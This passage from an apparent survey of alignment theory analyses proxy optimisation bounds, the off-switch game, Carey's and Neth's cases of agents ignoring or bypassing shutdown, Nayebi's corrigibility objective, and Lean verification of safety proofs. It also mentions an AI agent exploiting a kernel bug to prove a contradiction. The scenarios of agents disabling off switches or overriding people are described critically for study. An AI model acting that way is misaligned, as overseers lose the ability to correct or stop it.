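A proxy with too little information for full optimisation can still be useful to a weaker optimiser. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law, because the right amount of optimisation is neither too much nor too little. They use the same kind of KL penalty as the coverage theorem, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ for the optimisation pressure. The penalty keeps the agent close to $P_0$, a random choice among the policies that look best without any information. They prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information achieves an average true value above the contemporary value at some $\lambda>0$. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value.

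The proof uses the proxy $\hat R=\eta R+\text{noise}$, with independent normal noise for each outcome. Shrinking $\eta$ makes the proxy's information about $R$ arbitrarily small. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the noise is equally likely to favour good and bad policies, so its effects cancel on average, leaving the small contribution from the true reward. Average true value therefore rises at first, at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance of true value among the policies in $P_0$.

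That rise can be very small. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is truly worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. The variance is 0.01, so with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ the gain is about 0.0001. The theorem supports the claim that some optimisation can be better than none. It does not support the abstract's stronger claim that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", and it does not give designers a way to find the right $\lambda$.

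Raising $\lambda$ also doesn't always take the agent from safety to catastrophe. The penalty is infinite for any policy that $P_0$ never chooses, so the agent is limited to policies that $P_0$ sometimes chooses, however large $\lambda$ gets. If all policies look equally good beforehand, which Marklund and colleagues consider typical, raising $\lambda$ without limit reproduces the dangerous optimiser of the main theorem. If only a few cautious policies look best, the agent stays among them at any value of $\lambda$.

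### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate to agree, without assuming that all the information comes at the start. There are $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, each of which scores states between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and exchange messages. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$.

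The most general lower bound is that, for some objectives and beliefs, any method of communication takes at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. In an earlier version of the proof, Nayebi (2025) shows that each pair needs about $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits per objective, then adds this up over all pairs and objectives.

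With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, one person and one AI system need about 5.6 bits per objective, so a million objectives would take about 5.6 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes. The bound becomes enormous only with an enormous number of objectives. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi gave the example of a separate objective for every state. If 50 yes-or-no features describe a state, there are about $10^{15}$ states, and the same calculation gives nearly 800 terabytes.

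Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set. Nayebi has separately proposed such a set for keeping AI systems correctable. The theorem supports the conclusion about intractability only if human values amount to an astronomical number of objectives that people have to settle one by one. As in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, each item requires little information, and the total depends on how many items have nothing in common.

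For a narrower class of methods, the number of states matters even with few objectives. If each bit of a message changes the agents' beliefs only gradually, and they first construct a shared starting belief in a particular way, the cost is at least on the order of

$$M N^2\left(D\nu+\log\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

Here $D$ is the smallest number of states for any objective, and $\nu$ is a lower limit on how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. With $10^{15}$ states and $\nu=0.1$, one objective takes on the order of $10^{14}$ bits.

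Agents with limited computing power may have to sample to learn one another's beliefs. Nayebi proves that detecting a difference of $\nu$ can take on the order of $1/\nu$ samples, which is exponential in $D$ if the difference is as small as $e^{-D}$. From this and the previous bound, Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. But a difference of $\nu$ in initial beliefs changes the expected score on an objective by at most $\nu$, so such agents already almost agree on average. The undetected difference becomes dangerous if an optimiser searches for the rare state where it matters, and Nayebi's model contains no such optimiser.

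Nayebi also calculates that two computationally limited agents might need about $10^{10^{13}}$ operations to agree on a single objective. This is an upper bound for one method of communication, so it shows that the method's guarantee is weak but doesn't show that agreement requires that many operations. Nayebi proves that agents with unlimited computing power can always agree, using a number of messages proportional to the number of states.

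Agreement also differs from safety. Two agents can agree on a wrong score, and a designer who has conveyed enough bits to make an AI system safe may still disagree with it about many things.

### Whether training data already supply the bits

In an online discussion of these bounds, one reader suggested that pretraining, in which a language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, might make them less of a problem. Even if human values are large, complex and fragile, a model might be able to deduce nearly all of them from that text. People would then only have to point it to the right part of what it had learned.

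Nayebi replied that this doesn't evade the lower bound, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses. Building that index requires resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the same information is still needed. The reader accepted this, but answered that 30 trillion tokens of text hold about $10^{15}$ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

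Both points are correct. A lower bound on total information applies wherever the information comes from, but whether people can meet it depends on how much they still have to add. If a model had already learned a million candidate objectives and one of them was right, about 20 bits would be enough to select it. The text in the reader's example also contains about 400,000 times the bound of 2.3 billion bits.

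Even a large body of text may lack the information a safe objective needs. People have written a lot about blackouts but very little about outcomes that only a superintelligent system could produce. A model can extrapolate from what people wrote to those outcomes if preferences have enough structure, but not under the independence assumption of Marklund and colleagues. The 20-bit pointer also works only if the right objective is among the candidates and people can recognise it. Feedback that favours a wrong candidate, as in Dragan's restaurant-booking example, would select the wrong objective however much information the model contained.

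## Agents that are uncertain about their objective and defer to people

Most of the optimisers discussed so far treat the proxy as the goal itself, but a system can instead be designed to treat it as evidence about a goal it doesn't know. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) repeats three principles for such a system: its only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Such a system might have a reason to be corrigible, that is, to let people correct it or switch it off.

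### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to rewards that people write by hand. In its example, a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer thinks only of grass and dirt, so the proxy reward they write has no penalty for lava. A robot that optimizes this proxy reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

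They assume that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the environment they have in mind. If $w$ is a possible true reward and $\hat w$ the proxy, then

$$P(\hat w\mid w)\;\propto\;e^{\beta\,V_w(\hat w)},$$

where $V_w(\hat w)$ is the value, by $w$, of the behaviour that $\hat w$ produces in the training environment, and a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. Since the training environment has no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it explain the proxy equally well. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay as uncertain as they were before it saw the proxy.

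Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose that crossing lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward would cross the lava to save a single step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample several possible rewards and choose the path that does best in the worst case, so it would accept a detour that lowers its reward by up to 10.

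In small grid worlds, the robot entered lava much less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. It did less well when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava. In another test, lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on the other, and the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

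A robot that uses this method to avoid everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and its model of the designer's mistakes leaves out systematic bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### The off-switch game

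*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to defer to a person. The agent can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting while the person either approves it or switches the agent off. The agent aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain what the action is worth to them.

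Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A perfectly rational person approves it exactly when it is good, so deferring is worth $0.6\times10=6$. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth $0.6\times0.9\times10-0.4\times0.1\times20=4.6$. The table compares this agent with one that is certain the action is worth +10. All values are the agent's own estimates.

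| Agent's belief | Person's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Certain of +10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain of +10 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The main theorem is that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Writing $U$ for the value of the action, the advantage over the next best option is

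$$\min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\}.$$

The first term is what the agent would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 6 and 8, so the advantage is 6. The advantage exists only because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the agent off, deferring would be worth −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

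When people are less reliable, the agent has to weigh its own uncertainty against their mistakes. The uncertain agent in the table defers until the person errs more than about 43% of the time, while an agent with no uncertainty defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that refusing to defer can be right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

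"The Off-Switch Game" warns against making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it then becomes less useful. The paper also acknowledges a limitation of its model, in which the agent can learn only from the person's decision. An agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

### Misspecified priors

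The certain agent in the last row of the table overrides the person. If the chances are really 60% and 40%, it gets −2 on average, whereas deferring would have given 4.6. An agent that is less than certain can make the same mistake. If the person errs one time in ten, the agent acts without asking once it gives the good outcome a probability above 18/19, or about 95%. The uniform-error bound covers such mistakes, but it guarantees little for the certain agent, which misjudges the value of acting by 12.

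Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an agent can be uncertain about its objective and still ignore people. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever orders they give.

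An off switch doesn't help if the agent is free to ignore it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the agent disobeys. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty agent will avoid the place where the switch works if it can.

Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed agent shut down when it should be working. A reward that equals exactly what the agent expects from continuing is better, but the agent still avoids the switch if doing so brings even a slight benefit.

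Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same problems as the sign error. The theorem about deference assumes the agent's beliefs are correct, but people most need an off switch when something in the system is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it, and thinks this is feasible within CIRL.

### Preferences the agent can't represent

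*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives a series of orders, infers the person's preferences from them, and then takes the action that best fits the preferences it has inferred. If its model is correct, the best such agent does at least as well as one that always obeys. This agent obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational, so always obeying gives worse results when people make mistakes.

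However, an agent may wrongly disregard a person's order when its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an agent can take a fast and cheap route, a slow and expensive one, or one exactly halfway between them in speed and cost. The person orders the halfway route because it is quiet. If the agent's model includes only speed and cost, with a fixed weight for each, no choice of weights makes the halfway route the single best option. The agent therefore treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

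In simulations, agents whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than agents that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made agents more obedient, and these agents still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards models with too many features. They also prove that a wrong estimate of how rational the person is does no harm if the agent uses the preferences that best fit the person's orders, for the same reason that a wrong $\beta$ was harmless in reward inference. This result does not hold if the agent also uses a prior.

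The paper proposes a test for whether the agent's model is missing features. The agent first obeys a set of orders, ten in the experiment. For each order, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone, then checks whether the order is the best choice under those preferences. If it often isn't, the model probably lacks a feature, and the agent should keep obeying. When features were missing, agents that used the test did better than agents that didn't.

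Carey replies that the test works only if the agent perceives its own options correctly. Suppose the agent records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

### Neth's argument

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent may refuse to defer even without a bug or a missing feature. For example, an AI assistant might be deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, believing that the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a user whose answers are always right is worth 40.5, because it avoids the one booking in ten that would lose value, by 5 on average. If the user's answer is misleading with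 probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\epsilon$. The assistant therefore books without asking when $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, so an error rate above 1.2% is realistic. If the agent is even more confident, a lower error rate is enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened the value of deferring to the value of free information, which never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Neth points out that deferring also gives the person control of the outcome, whereas an agent that only learns the user's answer can book the hotel anyway. Not all agents value information, and one that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it. The theorem about information also assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is computationally intractable in general.

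If the assistant's prior is accurate, it is right not to ask, because the user gains from its decision and even a perfectly reliable answer would have added only 0.5. Neth accepts this for a reasonable prior. But people turned to uncertain agents because they couldn't write down the right reward, and the right prior over their preferences is presumably just as hard to write down. This difficulty is the strongest part of the argument. The hotel example shows only that deference can fail. The failure does serious harm when the agent is confident and wrong, as in Carey's example.

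Neth argues that nobody has shown such cases to be rare, and that even if they are, one irreversible mistake could be enough. Neth also argues that a proof built on strong assumptions about the agent gives strong guarantees but may not apply to real systems, while one built on weak assumptions covers more systems but guarantees little.

### What defenders still claim

Later papers on the off-switch game make more limited claims. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the agent to have any belief about the action's value and describes deference as a balance between the agent's confidence in its own decision and its confidence in the person's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people are only partly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the agent to leave its switch alone. This is a good reason not to build agents that are certain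 of their objective, and it is consistent with what Carey and Neth say, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty. It assumes a perfectly rational person and a correct prior, but the person and the agent each see something the other doesn't. In one example, the agent has a program for deleting files and the person knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations of what the two see are equally likely.

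| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

The agent sees only the column and the person sees only the row. If the agent always asks, the person should approve in the version 2 row and refuse in the version 1 row, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the version 1 program without asking and asks only about the version 2 program. The agent makes some mistakes with the version 1 program this way, but they are mild.

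The agent's refusal to ask benefits the person here, so it isn't a failure of alignment. But it means agents with private information can have good reasons to bypass people, and an outside observer can't easily tell good reasons from bad ones. If the agent could tell the person which program it had, the person could make every decision, and the result would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a little, makes the agent defer less often.

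### Ranking safety above the task

If deference can't safely depend on what the agent believes, designers could reward it directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions one proposal that needs no uncertainty about the objective, Thornley's idea of an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers another, with theorems. The agent's objective has five terms, in order of priority:

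1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a set of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task: a value between $-B$ and $B$.

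Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, which normally means that no amount of a lower value can make up for any loss of a higher one. In fact the agent maximises a weighted sum. The weights $\alpha_1>\dots>\alpha_5>0$ are far enough apart that the lower terms can't outweigh a violation:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5,$$

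where $c$ is the smallest penalty above zero that the fourth term can give. With $B=1$ and $c=1$, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough.

The single-round theorem holds exactly. In a version of the game of Garber and colleagues, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. If a policy sometimes acts without approval, making it wait instead raises the first term by 14 under the weights above. The truthfulness, impact and task terms can fall by at most 8, 3 and 2, a total of 13, so waiting is always better. By the same comparison, telling the truth gains 8 and loses at most 5, and keeping impact low gains 3 and loses at most 2.

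This argument doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about the task or on the person's reliability. The agent that was certain of +10 would now wait, even for a person who errs one time in ten. This answers Neth's objection about the prior as it applies to deference. It also resembles what Carey asked for, since the first term is simple enough to check separately.

Nayebi's construction has two weaknesses. Nayebi motivates the separate terms with a proof that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment, but the five terms add up to a single reward. The impossibility proof assumes that the agent can replace its reward with a higher one, which it can't do in the single-round game. The second term, as Nayebi defines it, is also always zero. A switch counts as working if the off command leads to an "off" state, but the off states include every state that command leads to,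 so even a broken switch counts as working. Designers could define the off states independently of the command, but the proof that the five terms make the agent corrigible would then have to rule out approved actions that break the switch.

### What the learned terms have to satisfy

In practice, developers would have to learn some of the terms. Nayebi suggests using fact-checking tests for truthfulness, for example, and ordinary human feedback for the task. A second theorem bounds the probability that the agent acts or switches itself off without approval, lies, or has an avoidable impact:

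$$P(\text{violation})\;\le\;\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

The margins $\Delta_i$ are the differences in the proof above, which here are $14-13=1$, $8-5=3$ and $3-2=1$. The model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned weighted sum, and the control error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one.

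Nayebi's abstract describes the terms as learned "to mean-squared error", but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. This is the premise of the uniform-error bound, and a test on sampled histories can't establish it. The premise is especially hard to meet here because two of the terms jump between −1 and +1. If a lie detector scores a single lie as truthful, its error on that history is 2, which becomes 8 when multiplied by the weight of 4. The bound then guarantees nothing, no matter how rare such lies were in the test data.

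Small errors matter because the weights magnify them. The weights above add up to 20, so if each term is wrong by at most 0.001, the weighted sum can be wrong by 0.02. With perfect optimisation, the bound on the probability of a violation is then about 19%. If each term is wrong by 0.01, the bound exceeds 100%. Better weights would lower these bounds by a factor of less than four.

Nayebi also measures the control error by the true terms. This assumes that training on the learned terms has already produced a policy that is nearly optimal by the true ones, which is much of what needs proving. The gap is easy to fix by assuming instead that the policy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ of the best by the learned sum. The three-step argument then shows that it is within $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ of the best by the true sum, so the theorem holds with a 2 in place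 of the 4.

Nayebi accurately describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation, but that problem limits every guarantee for learned reward models. Having separate terms makes part of it easier, since people can check a log to see whether an agent waited for approval. Truthfulness and impact are much harder to score, particularly when the agent has information that the people checking it lack.

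### More than one round

The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent acts repeatedly. Over $T$ rounds, the bound on the probability of any violation includes the factor

$$1+\frac1\gamma+\frac1{\gamma^2}+\dots+\frac1{\gamma^{T-1}},$$

which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The margins also have to exceed $2S\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $S$ is the largest possible reward in one round. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for $\gamma$ below 1/3 at best. In fact the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of $S$, so meeting all three conditions at once requires $\gamma$ below 1/11. Such an agent gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the present one. At $\gamma=0.09$, the factor for ten rounds is nearly 3 billion.

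For larger $\gamma$, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Shrinking them all in proportion doesn't help, because the margins shrink too.

The condition on $\gamma$ rules out agents that break a rule now to score better later. If a shutdown ends the rewards for waiting, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ could lose 2 on the first term by disabling its switch once, but keep future rewards for waiting worth up to 9. In an online discussion, one reader objected that strictly ranked values work only for a short-sighted agent. Nayebi replied that the safety terms apply only to the current step, that the agent satisfies them by waiting, and that only the task involves the distant future. That design is sensible, but the agent in the theorem maximises the discounted sum of all five terms, including the safety terms.

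Two further results for repeated play guarantee very little. The first concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits no violation, the probability that the meter ever exceeds $\lambda$ in $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For $\lambda=0.5$ and $T=10$, this bound is 98.8%. The second result guarantees that people benefit overall, but only if the expected task value in every round is at least $B$. Since $B$ is also the maximum task value, the condition holds only when every round is perfect, and the formula then permits no error.

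The multi-round theorem also covers agents that the original agent creates, provided they inherit the same five terms. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can rewrite the terms, no program can determine for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi proposes estimating the violation rate from noisy samples and declaring an agent safe if the estimate is below 25%. This test can't establish that violations never happen.

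Perfect corrigibility doesn't guarantee that an agent is beneficial. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent waits for approval and tells the truth, but still takes the harmful action once the person approves it. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, people don't lose on average if shutdown itself isn't harmful and they switch the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, given what they can see. In the game with +10 and −20, an agent that always waits is worth −2 to a person who approves everything, the same as an agent that never asks.

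## What a proof about an objective establishes, and how to state its strength

Nayebi's single-round proof of corrigibility is valid, but the term for keeping the off switch working is always zero as Nayebi defines it. A theorem about an objective can therefore be true without meaning what people take it to mean. Anyone relying on such a theorem needs to know whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement matches the prose describing it, and whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the real system.

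Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, list four conditions for relying on a computer-checked proof that a system is safe:

1. The checking program accepts only genuine proofs.
2. The underlying mathematical theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.
3. The definitions capture what people mean by safety.
4. The model in the proof matches the system that people deploy.

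The proof itself does not establish that it is valid, which depends on the checker and the theory; that its statement matches the prose, which depends on the definitions; or that its assumptions hold, which depends on the model.

### Whether the proof is valid

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*). People have to check the rest by reading them. The three withdrawals reflect only mistakes found within a day, so they don't establish an error rate for the manuscripts.

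Some mistakes in proofs matter much more than others. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that an older theorem about unhackable pairs was missing a condition, but the omission affected only a few unusual sets of policies. A sign error can be much worse, since it may turn an upper bound on lost value into a lower bound.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so it would reject a proof that depended on a sign error. The kernel itself can have bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed one in version 4.32.1 and three more in version 4.34.0. An OpenAI agent had used one of these three to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. OpenAI built its October collection on the version released after these fixes. Using a second, independently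 written checker further reduces the risk that a bug lets a false proof through. Once Lean has checked a proof, the more likely problem is that the theorem isn't the one people wanted to prove.

### What Lean cannot check

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for AI-written Lean code that passes the checker but doesn't match the original mathematics. Suppose an AI system translates the statement 3/2 = 1.5 but doesn't specify the type of number. Lean then treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1. Lean accepts a proof of this because it is true for natural-number division.

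Other translations go wrong by using a different definition, adding or dropping an assumption, replacing the goal, or confusing "for every" with "there is". The last error matters a lot for claims about objectives, because a theorem about every proxy of some kind is far stronger than a theorem about one. Authors can make similar mistakes in prose, as Neth found in the introduction to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper.

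An extra assumption can restrict a theorem to trivial cases. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from FormalSLT, a project on statistical learning. The theorem concerns a sequence of random fluctuations, each of which averages zero given everything known beforehand. An earlier version also required the value of each fluctuation to be known beforehand. A number that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so that version applied only when every fluctuation was zero. The developers noticed the problem and fixed it.

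OpenAI's collection also contains a mismatch. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, so readers can take it into account.

Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects, of which 110 did not match. They went looking for discrepancies, so this doesn't show that more than half of all formalisations are wrong. The best of six language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 56% it would have scored by calling every pair a mismatch. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the initial reference labels, and a person decided only the cases where its label was uncertain, so the score partly measures agreement between two models.

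Finding every mismatch is much harder. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to link each phrase of a mathematical statement to the matching Lean code and mark the defects. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall at locating defects. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, but in only 4.5% of the items with two or more defects. Some items couldn't be judged because the researchers had withheld the surrounding text needed to settle the meaning. The best model recognised this in only 28.2% of those items.

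Experts miss defects too. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a textbook statement covers both real and complex numbers, but the version in an expert-curated benchmark covered only complex ones until other experts corrected it.

A theorem's meaning depends on its statement and the definitions behind it, but not on its proof, so people can read less when they check what it means. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that uses this to select the parts of a Lean project that a person should review. For one theorem about Brownian motion, it reduced the number of items to review from 227 to 14. In a cryptography project that consisted largely of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. Formal claims about AI safety will probably be more like the cryptography project, because so much depends on how they define harm, deference or catastrophe.

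### An alignment guarantee in Lean

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem. A lottery here gives each possible outcome a probability. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms, then by the theorem, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility. The axioms don't restrict what the agent wants, so an agent that values only catastrophes can satisfy them. Li nevertheless describes the work as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment".

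Li's claims about alignment depend on extra definitions, including a safety constraint that an aligned AI must satisfy. For any lottery $p$ that gives a catastrophe some chance, there must be a lottery $q$ that the AI likes at least as much. Li writes that this constraint establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", but every agent satisfies it, because $q$ can be $p$ itself.

An aligned AI also has to defer to human preferences. Write $p\succsim_H r$ if people like $p$ at least as much as $r$, and $\succsim_{AI}$ for the AI's preferences. The printed condition is that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

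$$\big(\text{for every } r,\;\; p\succsim_H r \text{ implies } q\succsim_H r\big)\quad\text{implies}\quad p\succsim_{AI} q.$$

Let $p$ be a blackout and $q$ a working grid. Anything that people like no more than a blackout, they also like no more than a working grid, so the condition applies. It then requires the AI to like the blackout at least as much as the working grid, which is backwards. If people's own preferences fit the expected-utility theorem, the only AI systems that satisfy the condition are indifferent to everything or have people's utilities with the sign reversed. Lean can't catch a reversal like this in a definition, although it would catch one in a proof.

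The printed axioms are also too strong, because only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them. Suppose an agent likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, likes $q$ at least as much as $r$, and strictly prefers $p$ to $r$. Li's continuity axiom then requires some mixture of $p$ and $r$ to be strictly better than $q$. If $q$ is the same lottery as $p$, mixing $p$ with the worse lottery $r$ would have to improve it, which Li's other axioms rule out. The usual axiom avoids this by applying only when $q$ is strictly worse than $p$ and strictly better than $r$. The textbook theorem is true and the repair is easy, but a formal proof from the printed axioms would establish almost nothing, because the theorem is trivial for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries.

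Li also writes that the work proves learned reward models have complete and transitive preferences. In the printed code, this result is an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The axiom is also false as printed, because the code allows a reward model to have any preferences that agree with its data, and the data may be a single comparison. Another function is supposed to compute an agent's utilities from its choices. A comment in the code lists 0.85 for Apple shares as part of the output, but the function relies on a placeholder that returns 0 for everything.

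Simply checking whether an agent that seeks catastrophe could satisfy the safety constraint would have revealed the problem. If such an agent satisfies a definition of safety, the definition is wrong.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an assumption that failed after researchers had proved valid theorems from it. The hypothesis was that it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions with at most three terms each. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Fortnow 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). The refutation also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis.

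One theorem that assumed the stronger version concerns edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. It states that if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can compute edit distance much faster than the standard method. The proof is still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, it no longer gives any reason to think that a much faster algorithm is impossible. The refutation doesn't provide such an algorithm either, so the theorem's conclusion may still be true.

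Theorems about proxies are more exposed to this kind of failure. The hypothesis about 3-SAT was a mathematical statement, so its truth could not change. But a limit on a reward model's error depends on a particular system and the answers it gives, so it can hold during testing and fail after an update or when users start asking different questions.

The theorems that relied on the hypothesis stated it as a premise, so researchers could tell which results the refutation affected. If a paper on AI safety mentions its main assumption only in an appendix, people who rely on the summary may not notice when that assumption fails.

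### A claim that alignment is impossible

Pessimistic theorems need the same scrutiny. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that aligning AI through machine learning involves "a fundamental logical contradiction" and offers five groups of mathematical results as confirmation.

One of Yao's results is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of a neural network's possible parameters. Yao starts with a network whose safety margin is at least the required level, notes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, and concludes that some network arbitrarily close by must fall short. But if a network exceeds the required margin, continuity implies that all networks close enough to it do too. For example, if the required margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.2, all networks close enough to it have margins above 0.1, and together they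 fill a positive volume.

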